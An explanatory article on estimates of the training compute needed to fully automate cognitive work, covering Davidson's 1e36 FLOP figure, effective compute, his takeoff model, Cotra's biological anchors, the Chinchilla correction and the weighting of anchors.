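# How much training compute full automation of cognitive work would take: the 1e36 FLOP estimate and its revisions

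## What the training requirement measures

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which are large collections of numbers called parameters. A computer adjusts the parameters step by step until the network does well on its training data. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and networks trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. Some forecasters therefore try to estimate the training requirement, which is the amount of arithmetic it would take to train AI that can do all the mental work people do for pay.

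In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson of the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) estimated that training AI to fully automate cognitive work would take about 1e36 FLOP. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. 1e36 means 10 to the power 36, and a factor of ten is one order of magnitude, or OOM. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* puts the largest training run to date at about 3e24 FLOP. His estimate is roughly 300 billion times that, or eleven and a half OOMs more.

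A developer trains a given network once, so the training requirement is a total, measured in FLOP. The finished network uses compute every second it works, so the runtime requirement is a rate, which Davidson's best guess puts at 1e16 FLOP per second. At that rate, 1e36 FLOP would run one copy of the system for about three trillion years, so hardware that could finish the training run in a year could then run about three trillion copies at once. Davidson, with some further assumptions, gets about 10 trillion. A shortage of compute for running AI therefore seldom holds up automation in his simulations, and most of the argument is about training.

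### Effective compute

Raw FLOP counts are a poor way to compare training runs from different years, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation. Davidson therefore uses effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by "software", his term for the efficiency of training algorithms relative to a base year. With 2020 as the base year, the unit is the 2020-FLOP, and a run's size is the number of FLOP it would have taken to train an equally capable system with 2020 algorithms. If researchers can now match a 2020 result with half the FLOP, the software multiplier is 2.

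Physical compute is itself a product of money and hardware, so the whole equation reads:

2020-FLOP in a run = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × 2020-FLOP per FLOP

Davidson quotes a price of one dollar an hour to rent an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1e14 FLOP per second. At that price, a dollar buys 3.6e17 FLOP and $100 million buys 3.6e25. If algorithms were ten times as efficient in 2025 as in 2020, which is Davidson's illustration, a training run that performs 3.6e25 operations would count as 3.6e26 2020-FLOP.

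Algorithmic progress can be counted in two ways. One is to keep the requirement at 1e36 FLOP and treat better algorithms as making each training run effectively larger. The other is to measure runs in physical FLOP and lower the requirement, so that tenfold better algorithms reduce it to 1e35. Davidson treats the two as equivalent, and they are, provided the same progress isn't counted twice. With algorithms a thousand times better than those of 2020, a run of 1e33 physical FLOP would meet the requirement, so 1e36 is not a prediction of how many operations any computer will carry out.

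### What the AI has to be able to do

Davidson calls the target artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with many competing definitions. He defines it as an AI system, or a collection of systems, that can readily perform approximately all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.

He defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. This covers almost all office work and much manual work. A plumber's cognitive tasks include looking at the leak, listening to the pipes, picking a plan and deciding from second to second what to do next. Turning the wrench is not a cognitive task, so AGI in this sense does not require robots.

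To define AI that can do a given percentage of these tasks, Davidson weights each task by how much people earned doing it in 2020. He puts the world's total labour income at about $50 trillion a year, so a task for which people collectively earn $500 billion has a weight of 1%. The weights matter a great deal for a milestone such as 20%, since they determine which sets of tasks add up to that share. They matter little at 100%, because AI must be able to do every task regardless of its weight. They still have a small effect because the word "approximately" presumably allows exceptions for a few tasks that earn people next to nothing.

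Under this definition of AGI, AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would find it profitable to do the engineering and rearrange their workflows so that the AI does it in practice, and if they could finish those changes within a year by making them a priority. This excludes a system that could do the job only after people had spent several years rebuilding the business around it. A system can meet the definition even if regulation or inertia has kept anyone from deploying it, so AGI could exist by this standard while much of the economy went on as before.

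Davidson also distinguishes performing tasks from automating them. AI counts as performing 100% of cognitive tasks once one copy could do any of them, but it could automate them all only when there is enough hardware to run copies in place of every human worker. The training requirement is for performing the tasks. His definition ignores the price of running the AI because he considers compute already cheap. If the human brain runs at 1e15 FLOP per second, a common estimate, ten rented A100s would match it for about $10 an hour.

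The definition has weaknesses, and Davidson concedes several in the notes to the summary that Open Philanthropy published. Nobody has a good way to measure what percentage of cognitive tasks AI can perform at a given time. The economy also has no fixed list of tasks, because new ones appear, some of them as a result of AI. And whether AI can take over one task may depend on whether it has already taken over related ones, a dependence Davidson does not model. The lack of an agreed measure seems the most troublesome for anyone who wants to check the number against experience, because two people can look at the same AI system and disagree about how far it has come.

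It is also a demanding target, because the system must be able to do even the hardest cognitive task. A system that could do 95% of cognitive work would change the world but still fall short. Ajeya Cotra set a somewhat lower target in Bio Anchors, the 2020 report from which Davidson took much of his method. She forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect at least as large as the industrial revolution's.

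### The premise that compute would have been enough

Davidson's training requirement exists only if some amount of compute, possibly astronomical, would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas and algorithms of 2020, and he assumes that it would. In his thought experiment, the experts of 2020 receive the extra compute and have roughly two to five years to experiment with it and design the training run. Anything researchers have invented since 2020 only reduces the amount of compute required. On this view, AGI comes from improving and scaling up the existing kind of machine learning, without a new paradigm.

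The premise gives experts years to experiment, which loosens the restriction to 2020 algorithms. With billions of times more compute than anyone had in 2020, they would learn a lot in four years, and some of what they learned would look like new algorithms. "2020 algorithms" therefore means something closer to 2020 algorithms plus whatever several years of trial and error would turn up. How many of these discoveries to allow before calling the result a new paradigm is a matter of judgement, and allowing more of them lowers the compute requirement. No experiment can settle the matter, because nobody had anything like 1e36 FLOP available in 2020.

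The methods of 2020 may have lacked some ingredient that no amount of compute could replace. Davidson's plain-language post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, explains that Bio Anchors treats the requirement as a probability distribution, so some of the probability can be assigned to "no amount would be enough". This is a reasonable way to record the doubt, but it does not resolve it. If no amount would be enough, no finite training requirement exists, and progress depends on discoveries whose timing a compute-based model cannot predict.

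A figure for compute alone could be too optimistic or too pessimistic. It is optimistic in that Davidson does not model data or training environments as separate inputs, and a developer with 1e36 FLOP but nothing suitable to train on would presumably fail. It could be pessimistic because Cotra estimated what it would take to train one unified system, whereas Davidson's definition of AGI accepts a collection of systems. He acknowledges that many systems, each trained with less compute, might together cover all the tasks before any single training run reached the threshold.

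### What the number does in the model

Davidson built the estimate into an economic model, the Full Takeoff Model, which the research group Epoch AI coded. According to Epoch's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model combines Cotra's framework with earlier macroeconomic models of automation to work out how long the economy would take to go from partial to total automation.

The simulation runs in small time steps. At each step, it computes the effective compute of the largest training run and converts this into the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform. It then calculates how much AI labour adds to economic output and to research on chips and algorithms, increases spending and improves hardware and software accordingly, and repeats the process with a larger training run.

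Davidson uses the training requirement to convert the size of a training run into the share of cognitive tasks the resulting AI can perform. In his best-guess scenario, a run of 1e36 effective FLOP yields AI that can perform 100% of these tasks, and a run of 1e32 yields AI that can perform 20%. He calls the ratio between the two runs, here 10,000, the effective FLOP gap. He interpolates for shares between 20% and 100%.

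So 1e36 fixes much more than the finishing line. If someone raises it by one OOM and leaves the gap alone, the threshold for 20% also rises by one OOM, and so do the thresholds in between. AI then starts to contribute to its own development later, because the simulated AI speeds up research only in proportion to the research tasks it can already do. (Davidson sets the thresholds for research on hardware and software slightly lower than those for the rest of the economy.)

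Davidson tested which assumptions mattered most by moving each parameter from a conservative to an aggressive value while holding the others fixed. He measures takeoff speed as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. The training requirement affected takeoff speed most, followed by the effective FLOP gap and then the penalty for having many researchers work in parallel.

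Two mechanisms explain that ranking. First, a low requirement limits the width of the gap. If AGI needs only three OOMs more effective compute than the largest run so far, and AI cannot yet do 20% of tasks, then fewer than three OOMs separate 20% from 100%. Second, a low requirement means that the largest run still uses a small fraction of the world's chips when AI reaches 20%. Developers can then raise that fraction, which is much faster than waiting for better chips or new factories.

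The model's forecasts depend heavily on the training requirement. Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with requirements drawn from a distribution based on Bio Anchors, and the median year for full automation was 2043, with a median takeoff of 2.9 years. When he repeated this with a distribution whose median was about 1e31 FLOP, five OOMs lower than his own, the median year moved to 2034 and the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years. The model's other settings are therefore of little interest until its user has a view on the requirement.

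*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, has the same basic structure as the 2023 report, linking the growing set of tasks that AI can perform to compute and algorithmic progress.

### Whether the base year is 2020 or 2022

Davidson's text and its companion website use different years for the training requirement. Davidson writes of FLOP "using 2020 algorithms", following Bio Anchors, which Epoch AI summarises as an estimate of "2020 training compute requirements". Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which introduces the website, instead refers to the "2022 FLOP required to automate all productive tasks".

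The 2020 and 2022 labels seem to refer to the same estimate. Epoch applies the 2022 label to the "aggressive" set of simulations, for which Davidson gives a median of about 1e31 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The year for the task weights also varies. The report uses economic value in 2020, while the plain-language post gives the year as 2022 in one place.

If the label is meant literally, though, the same requirement comes to a smaller number in 2022 FLOP, because algorithms improved between 2020 and 2022. The size of the correction depends on how fast they improved. Davidson mentions several rates, including two measured on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, and his deliberately cautious assumption for algorithms relevant to AGI. The fastest comes from his slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, where he notes that progress towards AGI might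 differ from that rate.

| Rate of algorithmic progress | Gain in efficiency over two years | In OOMs | 1e36 2020-FLOP restated in 2022 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 2.5 years (Davidson's cautious assumption) | 1.7 times | 0.2 | 5.7e35 |
| Doubling every 16 months (OpenAI, on ImageNet) | 2.8 times | 0.5 | 3.5e35 |
| Doubling every 10 months (Epoch AI, on ImageNet) | 5.3 times | 0.7 | 1.9e35 |
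| 0.4 OOMs a year (Davidson's slides) | 6.3 times | 0.8 | 1.6e35 |

Even at the fastest of these rates, switching between 2020-FLOP and 2022-FLOP changes the figure by less than one OOM. Davidson's uncertainty about the requirement spans many OOMs, so the choice between the two makes no practical difference. But at 0.4 OOMs a year, a requirement stated in 2026-FLOP would be 2.4 OOMs lower than the same requirement in 2020-FLOP, so anyone comparing a recent estimate with 1e36 has to convert it first.

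## Estimates from brains, genomes and evolution

In 2020 nobody had trained an AI system that could do all cognitive work, so nobody could measure the compute required. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) based its estimates on the human brain, which can do this work, and Davidson later adapted them. Choosing which fact about the brain to start from was difficult. Cotra considered the speed at which a brain computes, the total computation it performs as a person grows up, the size of the genome that builds it, and the computation that all animal nervous systems have performed since neurons first evolved.

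She calls these starting points anchors because she adjusts from each one. Three of the six anchors are based on the brain's speed. Assuming 2020 algorithms, the anchors' medians range from about 1e27 to about 1e41 FLOP.

### The size of a brain-like model

Cotra puts the most weight on the three anchors she calls the neural network hypotheses. Under all three, a transformative model would do about as much computing per second as a brain and would otherwise resemble the neural networks of 2020.

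The human brain has very roughly 1e15 synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Each passes about one signal a second, and a signal is equivalent to about one FLOP, which gives the common estimate of 1e15 FLOP per second. Scott Alexander goes through this arithmetic in *Biological Anchors*, his Astral Codex Ten review of Cotra's report. The estimate comes from Joe Carlsmith, another Open Philanthropy analyst, whose range ran from 1e13 to 1e17, so the first input to the calculation is uncertain by a factor of 10,000.

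Cotra multiplies the brain estimate by ten, for a central figure of 1e16. She does this partly because the AI researcher Paul Christiano briefly compared human technologies with their natural counterparts and found that the human versions tended to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy. She also compared AI systems with animals whose brains do a similar amount of computing. AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the video game StarCraft, came out about level with a honeybee, though Alexander complains in Astral Codex Ten that it isn't clear what a honeybee is supposed to be impressive at. This evidence doesn't support a factor of ten over a factor of one or a hundred.

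Cotra next estimates how many parameters such a model would have. An ordinary neural network uses about 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass, the computation that processes one input. She expects a model working at human speed to need between 0.1 and 10 forward passes a second. This range is consistent with human speech, at about 2.5 words a second, human reaction times of about a quarter of a second, and synapses firing 0.1 to 2 times a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She settles on about 30, a little above the middle on a logarithmic scale, because developers would have a reason to use fewer parameters. Dividing 1e16 FLOP per second by 30 gives about 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses and about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

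### The formula

The compute for a training run also depends on how much data the model has to learn from. Cotra's formula is:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, 1e16 FLOP in the central case. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second. In an example from the report, which Epoch AI repeats, people read three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words. Under this definition, the calculation doesn't depend on the speed of the hardware.

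A model with P parameters needs K × P^α data points, where P is 3e14 and K and α are constants. Cotra put α at about 0.8, relying heavily on a 2020 study of how language models improve with size. At that value, a model with twice as many parameters needs about 1.7 times as much data. In her worked example, K is 1,700.

H is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds: how long the model has to run, on average, before training can reveal whether a small change to the parameters made it better or worse. For a language model predicting the next word, H is about a second, because each prediction can be scored immediately. Astral Codex Ten contrasts playing a slot machine, where the result of a pull is known within a second, with founding a company, where results might take ten years. Training compute is proportional to H because each data point lasts for one horizon and the model computes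 throughout.

A reader of Cotra's draft questioned whether the relation is proportional. Cotra agreed that this was a big uncertainty but expected proportionality to hold in clean cases. For example, if someone inserted a blank frame after every frame of an Atari game, a model would have to process twice as many frames to learn the same thing, so training would take twice as much compute.

With the central values, the amount of data comes to:

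1,700 × (3e14)^0.8 ≈ 1,700 × 3.8e11 ≈ 6.5e14 data points

That is about two for every parameter. Cotra sorts the possible horizons into short, medium and long bands, each covering three OOMs. The middle of the short band is 32 seconds and the middle of the long band is a year, or 3.2e7 seconds:

Short horizon: 1e16 × 32 × 6.5e14 ≈ 2e32 FLOP

Long horizon: 1e16 × 3.2e7 × 6.5e14 ≈ 2e38 FLOP

These two lines differ only in H. The model would train for about 650 million subjective years at the short horizon and about 650 trillion at the long one. GPT-3's training text came to about 3,000 subjective years of reading.

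Cotra's medians are about 1e31 for short horizons, 3e34 for medium and 1e38 for long. The sums above are 20 times her short-horizon median and twice her long-horizon median. She combined probability distributions, whereas these sums use single values. Her short and long medians are seven orders of magnitude apart while the horizons are only six apart, so no single set of values for F, K, P and α could reproduce both.

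### How long the horizon has to be

Cotra described H as her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. She thought that models with short horizons could do a fair amount of paid work. For example, a model could learn to handle customer service calls by learning first to predict ordinary text, then to imitate transcripts of past calls, and finally to earn good ratings from customers, all with feedback that arrives within minutes. But she suspected that a transformative system would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as a person does.

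By that standard, the training methods of 2020 were very inefficient. AlphaStar played 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft, whereas human professionals train for a few. Developers had used stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting parameters, for decades without greatly reducing the amount of data it needed, so Cotra doubted that anyone would soon write an efficient learning procedure by hand. She thought developers would more likely use gradient descent to train a model that itself learns efficiently, an approach known as meta-learning.

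The long horizons come from meta-learning. Testing whether a change has made a model better at learning requires letting the model learn something and then measuring how well it did, which could take subjective months for a complex skill. Natural selection probably produced good learners in much the same way, over generations that lasted months or years, and Cotra uses the length of a generation as her default guess for H.

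Cotra applied the formula to a smaller case, a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person, with a horizon of one hour. If the model needs 3e9 parameters and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second, which puts it somewhere between a bee and a mouse, the formula gives 2e25 FLOP, or about $200 million at the prices she assumed. (Her printed calculation has 1e11 where the parameter count belongs, but her total follows only from 3e9.) The expense would explain why nobody had built such a model by 2020, but so would the lack of a working method, so the example is more useful as an illustration of the theory than as evidence for it.

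Cotra also lists reasons why training with shorter horizons could be enough. People can reward a model for steps that they expect to pay off later. Developers can train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain them together. What a model learns on short problems may carry over to long ones, as the rules of addition carry over to longer numbers. The long-range part of a task may also be simple enough to learn from a few examples. OpenAI's system for the team combat game Dota played strongly with a horizon of about two minutes, although a match lasts about twenty, largely because it was good at fast-paced fighting.

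If training requires a mixture of horizons, their average determines the compute required, and a small share of long horizons can account for most of that average. If 99% of data points last a second and 1% last a year, the average is over three and a half days. Cotra also considered a version in which a fixed fraction of the data goes to the shortest timescale, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 4.4 years if that fraction is 20% and 15 minutes if it is 80%, so the training requirement changes by a factor of about 150,000 depending on a number that nobody had measured.

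Some newer evidence suggests that models can manage with shorter training horizons. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) reports experiments with AI agents trained on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Agents trained on shorter tasks could often do longer ones without further training. Training also became more stable when the researchers bundled several steps into one action or split the goal into subgoals. Cotra had hoped this might happen, although tasks like Sudoku are very different from running a research programme.

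A more basic problem is that H may be impossible to measure for the tasks that matter. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch, tentatively concludes that horizon length isn't a practical way to estimate the compute for transformative AI. H is hard to measure accurately, and developers can save compute in ways the formula leaves out, such as training a model on easy examples before harder ones. If that conclusion is right, the choice between 1e31 and 1e38 FLOP rests on intuition about H.

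### A lifetime, a genome and the history of animals

The lifetime anchor counts the computation a human brain performs from birth to peak productivity, so it doesn't use a horizon length. That period lasts about 32 years, or 1e9 seconds. At 1e15 FLOP per second, the brain performs 1e24 FLOP in that time, only about ten times the compute DeepMind used to train AlphaStar.

Cotra raises this estimate by three orders of magnitude, to 1e27, though she says the size of the adjustment is somewhat arbitrary. She does so partly because training GPT-3 took about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading, and training AlphaStar took 10,000 lifetimes of play. Training a model is also more like manufacturing a product than running it, and in Christiano's comparison, human products cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to make than their natural counterparts. Babies may also get a head start from evolution, such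 as an innate sense of faces or the structure of language. Her median rises to about 1e28 once she gives less weight to amounts of compute that developers could already afford.

She thinks this anchor is probably wrong. It could be right if a model far smaller than a brain were enough and could learn from feedback every few seconds, or if researchers found a way for a large model to learn as efficiently as a child. She saw no good reason to expect either within a few years of 2020.

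For the genome anchor, Cotra returns to the formula with a much smaller P. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, and she sets the number of parameters equal to the number of bytes, 7.5e8. Her reasoning is that evolution searched among compact genomes that grow into brains, which is a much smaller space than that of all possible brains, and that AI researchers might manage something similar. F stays at 1e16, and H runs from 1 to 32 years, because the purpose is still to find good learners. The median is about 3e33 FLOP. (Single values with K at 1,700 would give about 4e34.)

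Cotra doubts that anyone could quickly design such a network. It would perform millions of FLOP per parameter at each step, compared with 1 to 100 for ordinary networks, so its designers would have to learn how a genome specifies a brain or invent something equally good. She takes a looser reading more seriously, in which the genome's size indicates how many of an ordinary network's data points have to be long ones. But a mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, and the same reasoning implies that a model able to learn new video games would have cost only two or three million dollars. Nobody had such a model in 2020, which she counts against the anchor. Alexander objects more bluntly in Astral Codex Ten that the Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times the size of the human one, and that most of the human genome concerns things like kidneys.

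The evolution anchor estimates all the computation that animal nervous systems have performed. Neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, or about 1e16 seconds. For most of that time the typical ancestor was tiny, so Cotra treats the whole population as nematodes, small worms whose nervous systems perform perhaps 1e4 FLOP per second. With 1e21 of them alive at any moment, the total is 1e25 FLOP per second, or 1e41 FLOP over 1e16 seconds. Leaving out humans changes the total little, because seven billion human brains at 1e15 FLOP per second add up to 7e24 FLOP per second, less than the worms, and there have been that many people only very recently.

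Cotra leaves the centre of this estimate at 1e41 FLOP, though she sees good reasons to lower it. Natural populations were far larger than an efficient search would need, and luck often decided which animals survived. By this yardstick, AlphaStar should also have been only about as capable as the first jellyfish, because its entire training run used less computation than animal nervous systems collectively perform in a second.

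Some critics have argued for a higher figure because a developer who repeated evolution would also have to simulate the environment it took place in. Estimates of the extra computation range from about 5e27 FLOP, which would make no difference, to 1e60 FLOP for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule. A selection effect might also raise the figure. People can ask this question only on a planet where evolution produced intelligence, so a typical attempt might take more computation than the one that led to humans, by up to six OOMs on one estimate.

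| Anchor | What Cotra takes from biology | Horizon | Median requirement (2020-FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation of one brain over 32 years | Not used | 1e27, or 1e28 after the low-end update |
| Neural network, short horizon | Speed of the brain | 1 second to 17 minutes | 1e31 |
| Genome | Speed of the brain, size of the genome | 1 to 32 years | 3e33 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Speed of the brain | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3e34 |
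| Neural network, long horizon | Speed of the brain | 12 days to 32 years | 1e38 |
| Evolution | Computation of all animal nervous systems | Not used | 1e41 |

Some later summaries give different figures. Epoch AI lists medians of about 1e32 FLOP for short horizons and 1e37 for long ones, and Astral Codex Ten lists 1e30 and 1e36.

The genome and medium-horizon medians differ by only a factor of ten, but they don't independently confirm each other, because both use the same F and the same rule for how data grows with parameters. An error in F or in the rule would shift both medians together. The lifetime and evolution anchors depend less on the formula, and they are fourteen OOMs apart.

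### The Chinchilla correction

The value of 0.8 for α was soon out of date. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind compared two of their language models, trained with the same amount of compute. The earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters. The new one, Chinchilla, had 70 billion but trained on four times as much data, and it did better across a large range of tests. The researchers concluded that data should grow in proportion to parameters, which makes α equal to 1 in the Bio Anchors formula.

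K also has to change, to about 21, because the researchers recommended about 21 trillion data points for a model with a trillion parameters. Under the corrected rule, a model with 3e14 parameters needs 6.4e15 data points, compared with 6.5e14 under the old constants. The training compute required therefore rises about tenfold, to 2e33 FLOP for a 32-second horizon and 2e39 FLOP for a one-year horizon.

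The size of the increase depends on the starting point. Someone who made the same correction in a replica of Cotra's model found that the median rose by about 2.5 orders of magnitude. The replica had assumed only about 1.6e11 data points for a trillion-parameter model, whereas K = 1,700 and α = 0.8 give nearly 7e12, so the correction raised its data requirement by more.

Cotra took Chinchilla as a reason to raise the compute requirement. Her method estimates the model's size from the brain and then works out how much data a model of that size should be trained on, and Chinchilla increased that amount.

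Critics found this puzzling, because DeepMind had discovered a way to reach a given level of performance with less compute. The old method of training a larger model on less data still worked as well as before. They argued that an extra option could not increase the compute needed for AGI, so the estimate should have stayed the same or fallen.

Both conclusions follow from their premises. If AGI needs a brain-sized model trained on the ideal amount of data for its size, learning that this amount is larger raises the compute estimate. If AGI only needs a certain level of performance, the estimate falls, because a better training method reaches that level with less compute.

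The critics' premise seems more reasonable. Nothing suggests that brains balance size and data in the way that would minimise training compute for a computer. An animal can double its training data only by living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast, while a developer may be able to collect more text. Evolution may therefore have favoured large brains that make the most of scarce experience, and a smaller network with more data might do as well. Under the corrected rule, a model a tenth the size performs a tenth of the FLOP per subjective second and needs a tenth of the data, so it takes a hundredth of the compute to train. With a 32-second horizon, that is 2e31 FLOP, a tenth of the figure before the correction.

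Some participants in the debate replied that a smaller model could match a larger one on tests and still be slower to learn anything new. People learn from at least a hundred times less language than the models of 2022 did, and Cotra thought efficient learning was much of what a transformative model would need. We don't know how far a developer could shrink the model without losing that ability, and the formula can't be used to find out, because the model's size is one of its inputs.

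### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejects the whole approach in his essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argues that brains and AI systems use compute too differently for forecasters to infer the requirements of one from those of the other. The compute a task takes depends on the method, and the figure for the brain reflects the brain's method, so in his view it hardly matters whether forecasters multiply that figure by ten or by a thousand.

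In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander illustrates the worry with a Victorian scientist who wants to predict when people will build ships that travel through space. The moon travels through space, so the scientist measures it and concludes that ships will do the same once they are as big. Ships had been growing for centuries, but their size was the wrong thing to extrapolate.

Compute is a better choice than the diameter of the moon, since neural networks have become more capable with more of it. The objection is stronger against the conversion rate between brains and computers. The 3e34 FLOP estimate is meaningful only if the factor of ten for the inefficiency of AI, the data rule from language models and the horizon based on the length of animal generations are all roughly right.

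Yudkowsky offers a biological argument of his own, with some embarrassment according to Alexander in Astral Codex Ten. Yudkowsky thinks the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had earlier made a forecast from brain compute, went wrong by ignoring training. He suggests that the right anchor for training lies somewhere between evolution, in which blind chance eventually finds good designs, and childhood, in which a working mind learns as much as it can from its experience. He expects new paradigms to make AI training more like childhood. On Cotra's figures, that means moving from 1e41 FLOP for evolution down towards 1e24 for childhood, so his objection gives little support to anyone who thinks her requirement is too low.

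In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful for setting bounds. Bounds are easier to defend against Yudkowsky's criticism. As Epoch AI points out, training one giant model is an unusually brute-force way to get transformative AI, so an estimate for that route is a soft upper limit for the others. If 1e41 FLOP would be enough with 2020 methods, a better method would need less, even if it didn't resemble a brain. This argument supports the upper end of the range, but it gives no reason to treat any of the medians as a best guess, and a ceiling of 1e41 is 100,000 times higher than Davidson's 1e36.

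Cotra checked the exchange rate against the AI models of 2020. If the rate is about right, those models should have been substantially less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, which she thought was not obviously inconsistent with what people saw. The check is weak because nobody has a good way to compare a language model's abilities with a mouse's.

Events since 2020 have given some support to Yudkowsky's emphasis on methods. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra and Davidson came close on how much developers would spend and how much compute a dollar would buy, but badly underestimated algorithmic progress. They expected training to become about 30% more efficient each year, but its efficiency roughly tripled each year. Cotra had warned that she had done very little research on that part of the model. Over five years, 30% a year compounds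 to a factor of 3.7 and tripling to a factor of 243, a difference of nearly two orders of magnitude of physical compute that facts about brains or genomes would not have revealed.

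## How the 2023 model arrived at 1e36 and its spread

The medians of Cotra's anchors run from 1e28 to 1e41 FLOP, so any single estimate depends on how likely each anchor is to be right. Cotra used her judgement to assign those probabilities and combined the anchors into one distribution, with a median of about 1e35 FLOP for transformative AI. In 2023, Davidson raised that distribution by one order of magnitude, to a median of about 1e36, because he expected AGI to be harder to train. The size of this shift was also a judgement.

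### The weight on each anchor

For each anchor, Cotra estimated how likely it was that the minimum compute needed would be roughly what the anchor predicts. She worked down from the largest, the evolution anchor, and thought it about 90% likely that this much compute or less would be enough with 2020 algorithms. A run that size would have been almost twenty OOMs larger than anything a developer could reasonably afford, and could have trained a model more than eight OOMs larger than those of 2020. Most experts never consider runs like that, so she doubted they could confidently say one would fail. She gave the other 10% to the possibility that training would take more compute than evolution. She thought 25% would also be defensible, but couldn't see how anyone would defend 50%.

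She treated the long-horizon anchor as a cautious default. It assumes a model that does about ten times as much computing as a brain, feedback that arrives only after months or years, and no shortcut that would let developers train on quicker feedback. She thought there was an 80% chance that this much compute or less would be enough. This amount would fall short if gradient descent kept getting stuck on poor solutions, or if the model or its training data had to be orders of magnitude larger than she assumed. She saw no strong reason to be confident of either.

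She gave the medium-horizon anchor the most weight, 30%, because the shortcuts she had listed seemed quite likely to reduce a horizon of months to hours or days, but less likely to reduce it to seconds or minutes. She gave short horizons 20%, partly because several researchers had told her that learning to predict what happens next might account for most of the training compute. The genome anchor got 10% and the lifetime anchor 5%. The long-horizon anchor got 15%, the remainder of the 80% she had assigned to these five anchors together. The evolution anchor got another 10%, which brought the total to 90%.

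| Anchor | Cotra's weight | Median for transformative AI (2020-FLOP) | Rough chance that the requirement is below this median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 1e28 | 3% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 1e31 | 15% |
| Genome | 10% | 3e33 | 30% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3e34 | 50% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 1e38 | 73% |
| Evolution | 10% | 1e41 | 85% |
| More than evolution | 10% | No estimate | |

The last column is a rough calculation from the weights. For each anchor, it adds half of that anchor's weight to the full weight of every anchor that requires less compute, as if the anchors' distributions did not overlap. This puts the mixture's 10th percentile at about 1e30 FLOP, the 25th at about 5e32, the median at about 3e34, the 75th at about 4e38 and the 90th somewhere above 1e41. The real distributions do overlap, and the *Takeoff speeds report* puts the median at 1e35, half an OOM higher.

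The top 10% of the distribution is not tied to any particular amounts of compute. Cotra had no way to estimate how much compute might be needed beyond what evolution used, so she drew an arbitrary curve for it on her chart. In her forecasts, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century in that case. The mixture therefore has a median but no meaningful average.

The median also depends heavily on a few of Cotra's judgements. She put an 80% chance on the long-horizon anchor, or one requiring less compute, being enough, but she could see how someone might put it at about a third. By the same rough calculation, that change alone would raise the median to about 1e40, more than five orders of magnitude higher, even if her views on brains, parameters and data stayed the same.

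### The low-end update

Some of the anchors, especially the lifetime anchor, originally gave a fair amount of probability to training runs that developers could already afford in 2020. Cotra thought runs of that size were unlikely to be enough, because otherwise some company would probably have already trained a transformative model, or at least models with a massive economic impact. AlphaStar cost only about $1 million to train, and she expected companies would have spent much more if they had seen a good chance of large profits.

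She therefore removed practically all the probability below 1e23 FLOP, the size of AlphaStar's training run, and kept everything above 1e27 FLOP. Between those points, the share she kept rises evenly with each order of magnitude, reaching half at 1e25 FLOP. She then scaled up the remaining probability to total 100%.

The probabilities in the following example are illustrative and do not come from Cotra. They describe an anchor whose median is 1e27 FLOP before the update. For the two buckets between 1e23 and 1e27, the share kept is the value at the middle of the bucket.

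| Training requirement (FLOP) | Before | Share kept | Left after the cut | After scaling up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1e23 | 10% | None | 0% | 0% |
| 1e23 to 1e25 | 20% | A quarter | 5% | 7% |
| 1e25 to 1e27 | 20% | Three quarters | 15% | 21% |
| 1e27 to 1e29 | 30% | All | 30% | 43% |
| Above 1e29 | 20% | All | 20% | 29% |
| Total | 100% | | 70% | 100% |

The median in this example moves from 1e27 to about 1e28. The combined probability of the top two buckets rises from 50% to 71% without any new evidence about training runs of that size, only because smaller requirements have become less likely.

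Cotra's own cut removed about 30% of the probability in the lifetime anchor, about 10% in the short-horizon anchor and less than 5% in each of the others. Scaling each distribution back up to 100% hides this loss, so she accounted for it separately when she chose the weights. She considered the lifetime anchor less credible as a whole because it had put about 30% of its probability on amounts she now thought very unlikely, which is partly why she gave it a weight of only 5%.

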